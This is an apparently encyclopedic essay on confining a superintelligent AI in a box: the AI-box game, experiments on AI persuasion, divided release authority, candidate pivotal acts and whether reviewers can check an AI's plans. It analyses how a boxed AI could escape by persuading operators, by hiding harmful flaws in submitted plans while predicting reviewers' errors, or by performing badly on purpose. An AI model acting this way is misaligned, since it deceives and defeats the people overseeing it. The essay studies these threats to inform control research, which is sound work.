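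Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. A gatekeeper might have given in for a reason that would not apply to a real guard, such as hoping that news of a release would make people take the danger of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky has said that he used no special trick and bribed nobody, and one reader of the logs of Tuxedage's winning game confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, but outsiders cannot check these statements. The players also chose whether to take part and whether to write about it afterwards, so the published games may not be typical even of the games played. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

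Having a person play the AI probably makes the game too easy for the gatekeeper. If a human can win some of the time, a much more capable mind should win more often. But a real guard would have more reason to refuse, because giving in could cause an actual disaster, whereas in the game it releases nothing. On the other hand, a real AI could offer actual cures. A gatekeeper loses nothing by typing "no" for two hours, but operators would have to take what their AI wrote seriously to get any use from it.

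### What experiments on current AI have measured

Large experiments can now measure how well real AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a randomly assigned partner, and then rated it again. The partner was an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI discussing a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted 14 minutes or less.

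The human persuaders used for comparison were highly skilled. They included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was selected from 1,154 members of the public through a four-round persuasion tournament. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising company, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations.

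| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Forty-three of the human debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

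The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write replies of similar length at a similar speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it could fit into a conversation. This suggests that the operators of a boxed AI could reduce a current system's influence by slowing and shortening its replies, although it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

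In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

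### From survey participants to a forewarned guard

An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale doesn't measure how likely a guard is to open the box. The participants were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, and they had no particular reason to resist. A guard would know they were talking to an AI that might want to get out, and releasing it would break the main rule of the job. Giving away some of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller step than releasing something that might kill people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher.

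Still, among participants who first disagreed with the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Participants also seemed largely unable to detect false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Operators who know the subject should do better, but a boxed AI is most useful for questions on which it knows more than they do.

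Persuasion that wears off can still be dangerous, because one decision is enough to release the AI, and a real guard who changed his mind a week later could not undo it. The gatekeeper who let Tuxedage out later said, after a fair bit of thought, that he no longer stood by the choice. He described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while, rather than a momentary lapse.

Operators might also talk to the same AI every day for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect. Their experiments make it hard to argue that people are more persuasive than machines, at least in writing. They don't show that any current system could talk a trained guard into releasing it. A study of that would have to give participants a rule and a serious reason to keep it.

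### Unknown weaknesses in human psychology

Yudkowsky expects much worse from a superintelligence because so little is known about the human mind. When people cannot think of an argument that would move them, he says, a better searcher might still find one. The brain is extremely complicated and scientists understand only part of how it works, so nobody can list all the inputs that would change a person's behaviour. Some weaknesses persist even when people know about them. An optical illusion, for example, can still fool someone who understands exactly how it works.

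A comparison with software strengthens this argument. Engineers design isolation software to be secure and can read every line of it, yet the products that Babcock and colleagues examined still had critical flaws. Nobody designed the brain to be secure and nobody can check it line by line, so it would be surprising if it had no serious undiscovered flaws. In *AGI ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape through the people who look at its output. He thinks this is especially likely if its developers trained it on huge amounts of internet text, the kind of access that Chalmers warned against.

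But even if a weakness exists, an AI might not be able to exploit it through text alone. People who break into software can usually study a copy and try thousands of attacks on it in private. A boxed AI would have only a few operators to work on, and a clumsy attempt could lead them to shut it down. It could practise on a model of a person instead, but its success would depend on how accurate the model was. People have been trying to manipulate one another for thousands of years, and nobody is known to have found a form of words that works on everyone. If one exists, it is probably beyond human ability to find, so we cannot judge from human experience whether a superintelligence would find it.

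Measurements of current AI don't reveal any new human weakness that it exploits. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of human and AI persuaders. Human debaters also win arguments with facts, and the AI produced more of them. We would expect this result if persuasion improved gradually with ordinary abilities. But it is weak evidence about a far more capable AI, because tests of current systems would not reveal a weakness that only a far more capable one could find.

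### Dividing the power to release

The rules of the AI-box experiment give one gatekeeper full authority, but a laboratory does not have to. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game, Byzantine Laser proposed giving control of the computers and their outside links to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another member passed on a colleague's comparison with prisons, where a psychologist who talks to prisoners does not carry the keys to their cells. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because the decision belongs to a system that checks its staff and punishes disloyalty.

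Requiring several operators to agree before an AI is released could make it much less likely that the AI persuades its way out. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of persuading any given operator, and each operator decides independently. If any one of ten operators can release it, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 percent. If three particular operators must all agree, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

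Requiring several operators to agree helps much less if each one is easy to persuade. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of persuading each operator, it would still have a 73 percent chance of persuading all three in a group of three. Operators also don't decide independently. An argument that convinces one may convince the others, and the first to change sides can start arguing on the AI's behalf. Keeping the people who can release the AI from talking to it limits this, although they can still hear its arguments from a colleague. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, which would help to show how well such arrangements work, but he left them for others to try.

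Divided authority also protects only the decisions that people recognise as releasing the AI. The forum member who described the prison comparison pointed out that operators could in effect free an AI by running a program it wrote on a computer with an internet connection, or by building something it designed. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology device, even though a real AI could obviously use the device to get loose. The games therefore test whether an AI can persuade a gatekeeper to release it knowingly, which may be harder than escaping through something it designed.

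A laboratory could extend the same safeguard to advice. The forum member suggested sending the AI's answers to someone other than the person who asked the question. The laboratory could then require a second group to approve any program before anyone ran it and any design before anyone built it. This would stop a single operator whom the AI had persuaded, but not a harmful plan that looked good to everyone who read it.

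## Is there a simple, safe pivotal act?

Operators could avoid most harmful plans by asking a boxed AI only for things they understand, such as a better battery or a more efficient railway timetable, and throwing away any answer that puzzles them. Yudkowsky objects that answers like these would not stop other developers from building an AI that kills everyone. He thinks only an AI capable enough to be dangerous could produce an answer that would stop them. Several people have proposed exceptions, and his argument fails if even one of them works.

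### Why a weak AI would not be enough

In *AGI ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky describes a "safe-but-useless" trade-off. People often suggest that developers should use AI only for some harmless purpose. He usually replies that the purpose takes powerful thinking that isn't passively safe, or that achieving it would leave another company free to destroy the world six months later. His reasons for expecting every proposal to fail amount to a dilemma:

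1. Take any act that would stop all other developers of dangerous AI. People can either carry it out already or not.
2. If they can, they should do it now, and they don't need an AI.
3. If they can't, they need a system that can work out what they could not.
4. A system that can do that is not passively safe.

Yudkowsky thinks people can't carry out such an act today, because other AI developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them.

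Step 4 isn't true of every system. AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, works out things that people could not, and nobody worries that it will take over the world. Yudkowsky accepts that narrow systems can be fairly safe. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI published as a transcript, he said he would change his research plans at once if someone found a pivotal act that consisted entirely of proofs or of pattern recognition. He also thought an AI interpreting data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran would be less dangerous than one doing science in general. But he knew of no pivotal act that needed only these abilities.

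So the dilemma rests partly on a failed search for weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky writes that people have looked for them, but a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* who defended the idea of pivotal acts thought there had been little serious analysis of the options. An unsuccessful search by a few people is weak evidence that no such act exists. Yudkowsky's better reason is that stopping determined opponents everywhere takes a system powerful enough to do a great deal of harm.

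He also argues that developers couldn't train a narrow AI for the job. They usually train a system by letting it attempt a task many times and adjusting it after each failure. They couldn't afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and they wouldn't get a thousand attempts at destroying the world's GPUs because people would notice. The AI would have to practise on cheap, safe tasks and then succeed at something very different. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can do this to have abilities its developers didn't want, just as a system that drives red cars well can also drive blue ones.

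Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky about many of the dangers, disputes this account of training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he predicts that early systems will learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first working alongside many people. No system would have to jump from harmless exercises to a whole nanotechnology programme. That gradual path would give people more chances to notice mistakes, although the finished project could still be powerful enough to do great harm.

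### Melting all the GPUs

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of his GPU example, in which self-replicating machines work in the open air and do nothing except melt GPUs. He uses it only to show how much power a pivotal act would need. He thinks it would be needlessly difficult to do safely, because the machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated world without damaging anything else. He told Ngo he had a different act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but he did not name it because it too is outside the Overton window, the range of policies people are willing to discuss seriously.

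He also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking how each would apply to an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Often the proposed system couldn't do anything so powerful. If it could, he says, the method would no longer be enough to make it safe.

He says that melting the GPUs slightly overestimates the power required, but readers can't check this because he doesn't disclose the other act. The example may even be an underestimate. A commenter on Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) wrote that every government would treat the group responsible as an enemy and that countries would rebuild their chip factories. Another commenter agreed that the act would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new GPUs.

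The first commenter concluded that the group would need an AI that could defeat every country's military, and would probably have to become a world government. The second thought that propaganda or machines that are very hard to eradicate might be enough, but offered these only as illustrations. All of these involve spending years controlling what other people build. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a weak AI could not stop everyone by force. It also makes the example a poor guide to acts that other people would willingly accept.

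### Work that people understand but cannot finish

People can sometimes understand an act that they can't carry out. They may have the knowledge but lack the workers, time, money or agreement of others. Suppose engineers know how to check the software in a country's hospitals, banks and power stations for security flaws, but the job would take ten thousand of them five years. An AI that finished it in a week would have done something people could not do, yet an engineer could understand each flaw it reported.

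The argument set out at the start has a gap in its third step, which says that a good enough plan must use knowledge people lack, because otherwise they could carry it out today without the AI. People might have the knowledge but be unable to do the amount of work the plan requires. Yudkowsky's own example of running fifty researchers at ten thousand times human speed relies on this distinction between missing knowledge and missing time. Scanning their brains would take an extraordinary machine, but afterwards the researchers would do ordinary research with far more time.

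Even work that people can understand may be hard to check if there is a lot of it. Those fifty researchers would do over 40,000 person-years of work in a month. If an AI did that much, and people could check work ten times faster than they could do it, they would still need more than 4,000 person-years to check it all. In practice they would check a sample, and could easily miss a single flaw that the AI had hidden.

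The AI would not necessarily be passively safe either. A system that can do thousands of years of competent engineering in a month could also do a lot of damage, even if a good engineer could do each step. If rival developers had similar systems, they would get the same extra labour, so it would help a cautious group only if the group had it first, had more of it, or used it for something that favours defenders, such as fixing security flaws before anyone exploits them.

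So the dilemma leaves open the possibility of a pivotal act that people can understand but are too few or too slow to carry out themselves. To rely on this possibility, someone has to name such an act and explain why rivals could not undo it.

### Faster research on alignment

Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress than people can on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. He expected AI to do most of this work eventually, and thought solving intellectual problems might be safer than achieving outcomes in the world. An AI trained mainly to answer questions and make predictions might understand the world better than people do without acquiring their drive to pursue goals in it. He also observed that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so an AI might match Einstein at science well before it was equally good at taking over the world.

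Yudkowsky replied that this would be one of the most dangerous things to ask for. Designing nanotechnology is dangerous, but alignment research requires an AI to write code for other AIs and model human psychology in great detail. The results of intellectual work can still be harmful, because people act on them. He and Ngo identified three ways science differs from proving theorems. People have to judge the results, since no simple program can check them. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects.

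Ngo thought that an AI could have these abilities to a limited degree. For example, it might run experiments well for a few hours or days but lose track of its aims after a week, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, though not enough to make it safe. He then asked what people would do with an AI weakened in this way, since he could easily build something safe, such as a rock, if it didn't also have to be able to save the world.

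Christiano thinks such an AI would have plenty to do. He expects AI systems to help in a small way by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before any system can double the pace of AI research. By the time systems can do that, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too. In a separate dispute, Christiano is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky that people could tell good alignment research from bad.

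Faster research helps only if alignment gains more than the rest of AI development does. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment would take ten more years of research and a dangerous system only five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment will take one year and the dangerous system will arrive in six months. Christiano accepts that AI would shorten both timetables and that the problem would remain. A leading developer could improve the odds by devoting most of its AI's work to alignment, but it would risk losing its lead.

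Even if a boxed AI solved alignment completely, every developer would still have to learn of the solution and be persuaded to use it. In another online discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, an anonymous participant suggested that this should be possible, since nobody wants an AI with the wrong goals. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would build one anyway, because they expected it to be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. If he is right, something would also have to slow the developers who ignored the solution. But if fewer would ignore it than he expects, alignment research is probably the most promising use of an AI whose answers people can study at leisure.

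### Smarter people and faster ones

Arbital lists human intelligence enhancement as a possible pivotal act if the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively smarter than anyone alive. An expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart would not count. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120 would be a borderline case. The hope is that much smarter people could solve alignment themselves and would still have human values, so nobody would need to trust an alien mind's research.

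People could pursue enhancement without advanced AI, but perhaps not quickly enough. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, there would be three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI, before too many others could destroy the world with it. Children with enhanced genes would take about two decades to become researchers. A treatment for adults would be faster, but nobody has one that comes close to Arbital's standard. If an AI invented one, doctors would have to decide whether to trust a change to the brain whose effects they could not fully predict.

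Brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed using AGI to create accurate emulations and then running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies could track AI projects around the world and intervene before anything dangerous happened. The commenter preferred this to melting GPUs because it seemed easier to make safe and wouldn't destroy property on a huge scale.

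But an AI that can produce these emulations is far from passively safe. In Arbital's version, the AI avoids modelling human minds in detail but can still design and deploy molecular nanotechnology. The scans are also risky, and Arbital's list of catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals how the cortex works and quickly leads someone to build a hostile AI on the same principles. The emulated researchers would also have extraordinary power over everyone else, even if each was a faithful copy of a decent person. Emulation might be a better use for a dangerous AI than melting GPUs, but it still requires a dangerous AI.

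### Demonstrations that change minds

Critch argued that a company with advanced AI would not have to stop its rivals by itself. Before reaching AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and the outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Christiano also lists convincing demonstrations of danger as one way AI could reduce the risk.

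Showing officials that AI can be dangerous suits a boxed AI better than most candidates for a pivotal act. If an AI finds a way to break into a bank's computers, officials can have security experts try the method on a sealed copy of the system, without having to trust the AI's motives or follow a long plan. The demonstration could work even if the AI was untrustworthy, since that is part of what the officials need to know. It would be less convincing for dangers that only appear in more capable systems, and an AI could deliberately perform badly to make people less worried.

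The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would lead governments to act. In a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he compared AI to gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities and sometimes makes them more dangerous. This research had produced frightening results, and there were plenty of ideas for regulating it, but the world had not banned it. Wentworth thought a ban on dangerous AI would be even harder, because people already understand what a plague is, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and because AI has a giant economic incentive behind it that gain-of-function research lacks.

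The comparison shows that evidence of danger isn't always enough, but one case can't show that demonstrations have no effect or tell us how governments would respond to a different technology. Wentworth himself said it was not a great analogy, and used it to ask how a demonstration would lead governments to act together. Without an answer, a demonstration can start a political effort, but its later stages are unknown.

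### Whether one act has to be decisive

Christiano rejects the search for a single pivotal act because he thinks it produces unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI laboratories should do. Aligned AI systems could instead help in several ways, none of which has to be decisive by itself. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate risks, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if earlier systems had already repaired most security flaws and taken the easiest ways of making money, a hostile new AI could hijack fewer computers and make less money.

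A simple calculation shows how the two views differ. Suppose that *n* groups build powerful AI, and that each independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With five groups and a 90 percent risk from each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is one in 100,000. Halving each group's risk raises that chance to about 5 percent. Halving the risk three more times, to about 5.6 percent per group, raises it to 75 percent. Modest measures can therefore add up, even when the initial risk is very high. But if the number of groups grows to fifty, the chance falls back to about 6 percent. That is why Yudkowsky wants something that stops new groups from joining in.

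Christiano would reject the assumption that the risks are independent. If each aligned system makes the world harder for a hostile one to exploit, the fiftieth group is less dangerous than the fifth. Yudkowsky expects the time between the first such systems and the fatal one to be too short for this to matter much. He told Ngo that AI would probably stay at roughly human level for less than five years before someone could destroy the world by giving it more computing power. Christiano also expects rapid progress, with AI going from making minor contributions to doing most intellectual work in perhaps a few years. But he thinks AI will have transformed research before any system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology.

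Critch objected that groups do harm by planning a pivotal act. A company that intended to shut down its competitors by force would need employees willing to sabotage other people's property. He predicted that the company would have trouble working with outsiders, and that its staff would begin to distrust one another and feel pressure to use a powerful new system quickly. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their own safety and race to act first. He still wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI developers to be the ones planning to do it.

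Christiano adds that a company with enough power to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order. He thinks that states would correctly regard such a company as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Wentworth replied to Critch that he needed to do more than list the drawbacks of a unilateral plan. He also had to show that an act by many parties had a comparable chance of preventing extinction, and Wentworth thought a unilateral act was a far easier problem. Neither Critch nor Wentworth estimated these chances in any detail.

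In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described how companies and states could make the internet much more secure and install a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment running rogue AI. He called the result an "AI immune system". It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if many institutions separately built parts of it. He thought the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once.

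Yudkowsky answered that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the people in charge would stay friendly to their citizens. He said he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank that such acts are scary. This is a good criticism of Critch's example. Dividing the work among many institutions may make it more legitimate, but the finished system would still have to disable computers whose owners wanted to keep using them.

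The immune system would also have to recognise a rogue AI. A commenter who worked on secure hardware said engineers could protect the monitoring computers by filtering their network traffic and keeping the central controller off the wider network, but he doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that the detector would shut down harmless computers if it were too sensitive and miss real threats if it were too cautious. Frequent updates might make it more accurate, but would give attackers another way in. People understand much of this work and could use help with it, but nobody yet knows how to build a reliable detector.

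Another defender of pivotal acts warned against confusing a project that causes less harm itself with one that leaves the world safer. When US regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, extra committees and partners could make a careful AI project less likely to cause a disaster, but also slow it down until a careless rival overtook it. This commenter was happy to consider pivotal processes and objected only to ruling out single acts in advance. The warning matters more if a careless rival would arrive soon, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how soon that would be.

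### An international halt

Governments could instead agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence. This needs no discovery by an AI, so it is the clearest example of an act that people understand but have not carried out. The dilemma implies that they should simply do it now. But they lack agreement, and a cleverer plan from a boxed AI might not produce it.

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major governments could not prevent someone else from building AGI within three months to two years, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. When a participant asked about encouraging public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what a short delay would achieve if everyone died at the end of it. He also worried that officials would use the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*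 that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

MIRI now campaigns for the halt that Yudkowsky had thought so unlikely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI's *The Problem* calls on governments to halt development. According to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious messages and may rise up against AI if someone makes the case plainly.

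This changes the strategy more than the argument, since *AGI ruin* already made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in computer hardware and software. But a halt does affect the case against boxes, because if it held for decades, people would no longer need a boxed AI to save them within two years and would have time to work on alignment or human enhancement.

The most detailed version comes from MIRI's own researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training by counting the basic arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

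| Size of training run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would find chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI training, which would otherwise let developers build more dangerous systems within the same limit.

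Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They admit that it would give up some benefits of AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and end the American lead. Partial versions would gain little time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years. An AI of modest ability could help inspectors search power records for hidden data centres, which is work people can check, but it could not make governments accept the inspectors.

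Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. Christiano also calls a ban on powerful AI a difficult policy problem, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to such a challenge. But he gives a ban better odds of success than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He also sees no good reason to prefer a takeover by an AI company to ordinary political influence.

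Some heads of AI companies share the fear but keep building. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If each company reasons this way, none will stop alone, and a halt would need an agreement covering every relevant company and government.

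## Why might people be unable to judge a plan that works?

Suppose a boxed AI gives its operators a plan that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The AI is still confined, and nothing will happen until the operators decide to act. Yudkowsky thinks that even then they could not tell whether the plan was safe to carry out. He expects it to depend on things that nobody outside the box knows, so stronger confinement or more reviewers would not help.

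Operators might read an AI's plan and still not see why it works or what else it would do. Someone facing a much better player may also be unable to predict its next move, or to imagine all the moves open to it. These weaker claims are easy to confuse with the first, but neither limitation matters much to operators who can read the plan.

### Predicting, imagining and recognising

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly where it would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues more generally that where perfect play is impossible, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first person with artificially boosted intelligence. According to *Vingean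 uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the principle into a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. A commenter on Arbital's page had noticed a problem with this kind of reasoning, since anyone with enough time could find Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. So the proof shows at most that people can't predict a superintelligence by their own wits in a reasonable time. It has little bearing on a written plan, because people can read the plan instead of having to predict it.

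People can also know a lot about an agent whose moves they can't predict. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical chess player, RandomBlue, that picks moves at random with the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. You are equally unsure what either will do next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. But you can predict the result only because you know Deep Blue is trying to win. The operators of a boxed AI may not know what it is trying to do, and if its goals are bad, its competence makes its plan more dangerous.

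An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing a modern chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program is uncontainable at chess but easy to contain in the wider world. An agent that isn't smarter than people may still surprise them by searching where they don't look. In tic-tac-toe, greater intelligence gives no advantage against someone who knows the basic strategy, because that person can force a draw.

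Strong cognitive uncontainability is a more serious problem for a reviewer. It occurs when an agent uses facts that people don't know to form strategies they wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its home. Its members would understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would see no reason for the air to come out cold, because they wouldn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands.

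In Yudkowsky's example, nobody runs the cooling machine or explains it. Real operators could ask the AI for an explanation and could often test part of the design. A household that felt the cold air would soon believe that the machine worked, and a patient teacher could probably explain the link between pressure and temperature in an afternoon. So the example shows that people can fail to recognise a good design, but not that they are unable to learn why it is good. But a boxed AI would write both the plan and the explanation, and if it wanted to mislead the operators about the plan, it could write a misleading explanation too.

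### The argument in *AGI ruin*

Four entries in *AGI ruin*, on MIRI's website, contain the argument that people can't check a pivotal plan. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A powerful AI is smarter than people in the field where they want its help. It searches options that they don't, and they can't check in their heads every possibility it considers.
2. Its output acts on the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand. They can't tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good.
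3. A pivotal act that people can't carry out now will rely on something the AI has worked out and they don't know.
4. Seeing the design doesn't supply the missing knowledge, as the air conditioner illustrates.
5. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the plan. No output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use once people have checked it.

The third premise can mean that people lack a fact the AI knows, or that they also lack the background to make sense of its answer. Yudkowsky says that the AI knows, at the least, that a certain series of actions leads to the world we want. Any useful answer tells people something they didn't know, but that alone doesn't make it hard to check. For example, someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe can test the numbers they are given by turning the dial. The conclusion follows only if people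 also lack that background. Yudkowsky expects this to be true of pivotal plans, but he doesn't show that it must be true of all of them.

The second premise applies to human plans too. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody could explain how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Doctors prescribed it anyway because they could watch what happened to their patients. People usually deal with things they can't calculate by trying something on a small scale and stopping if it goes wrong. Yudkowsky replies that a first mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so nobody would be alive to stop the trial. The premise is therefore strongest for plans that people can't try on a small scale.

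### What a reviewer has to find out

Before carrying out a plan, the operators would want to know whether it would achieve its aim, whether its side effects would be acceptable and whether it hides a hostile purpose. Yudkowsky's argument covers all three questions, but it is stronger for some than for others.

People can often find out whether a plan achieves its aim without understanding it. The medieval household only has to switch the air conditioner on to see whether it works. Operators may be able to test parts of an AI's plan separately, and if a test fails, they lose only some time and money. For a few plans, the only real test is to carry out the whole plan.

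Side effects are harder to judge, because the operators don't know in advance what to look for. From around 1930, for example, manufacturers filled many air conditioners and other cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal because they didn't burn and were not very poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Engineers had understood for decades how the machines cooled air, but had missed what may have been the design's most important effect. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* describes an extreme version, in which an action has no bad consequences that people can recognise for many years, and by the time they appear the world has become too complex for anyone to evaluate them.

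An AI with a hostile purpose would choose its plan partly because the harm was hard to find, whereas nobody chose chlorofluorocarbons for that reason. Suppose reviewers miss one harmful flaw in a hundred. If an honest AI makes a harmful mistake, there is a 1 percent chance that they will miss it. A hostile AI could draft a hundred harmful plans in private and submit one that it expected the reviewers to miss. If the reviewers' errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the hundred would pass, and with a thousand drafts the chance is above 99.9 percent.

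This only works if the AI can tell which draft will pass. Yudkowsky thinks it could, because people who rate an AI's work make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". An AI trained to win people's approval will predict that approval best by accounting for their mistakes. He adds that nobody could promise to see through an equally smart, unfriendly human who was trying to fool them. His argument is therefore strongest for hostile plans, where the AI could fool people by knowing roughly what they overlook, even without using unknown laws of physics or being vastly more intelligent than they are.

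Reviewers can make it harder for an AI to hide something in a plan by demanding short plans and refusing any step they can't explain to each other. But they would then also reject some good plans, perhaps including the ones that made the AI worth consulting.

### Understanding everything or excluding disaster

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about working out all the results of a plan, which is more than people usually ask for. A building inspector checks that a block of flats won't collapse or trap people in a fire, without knowing who will live there or what they will do. Operators could likewise leave most of a plan's effects unknown if they had good reason to believe that none would be catastrophic.

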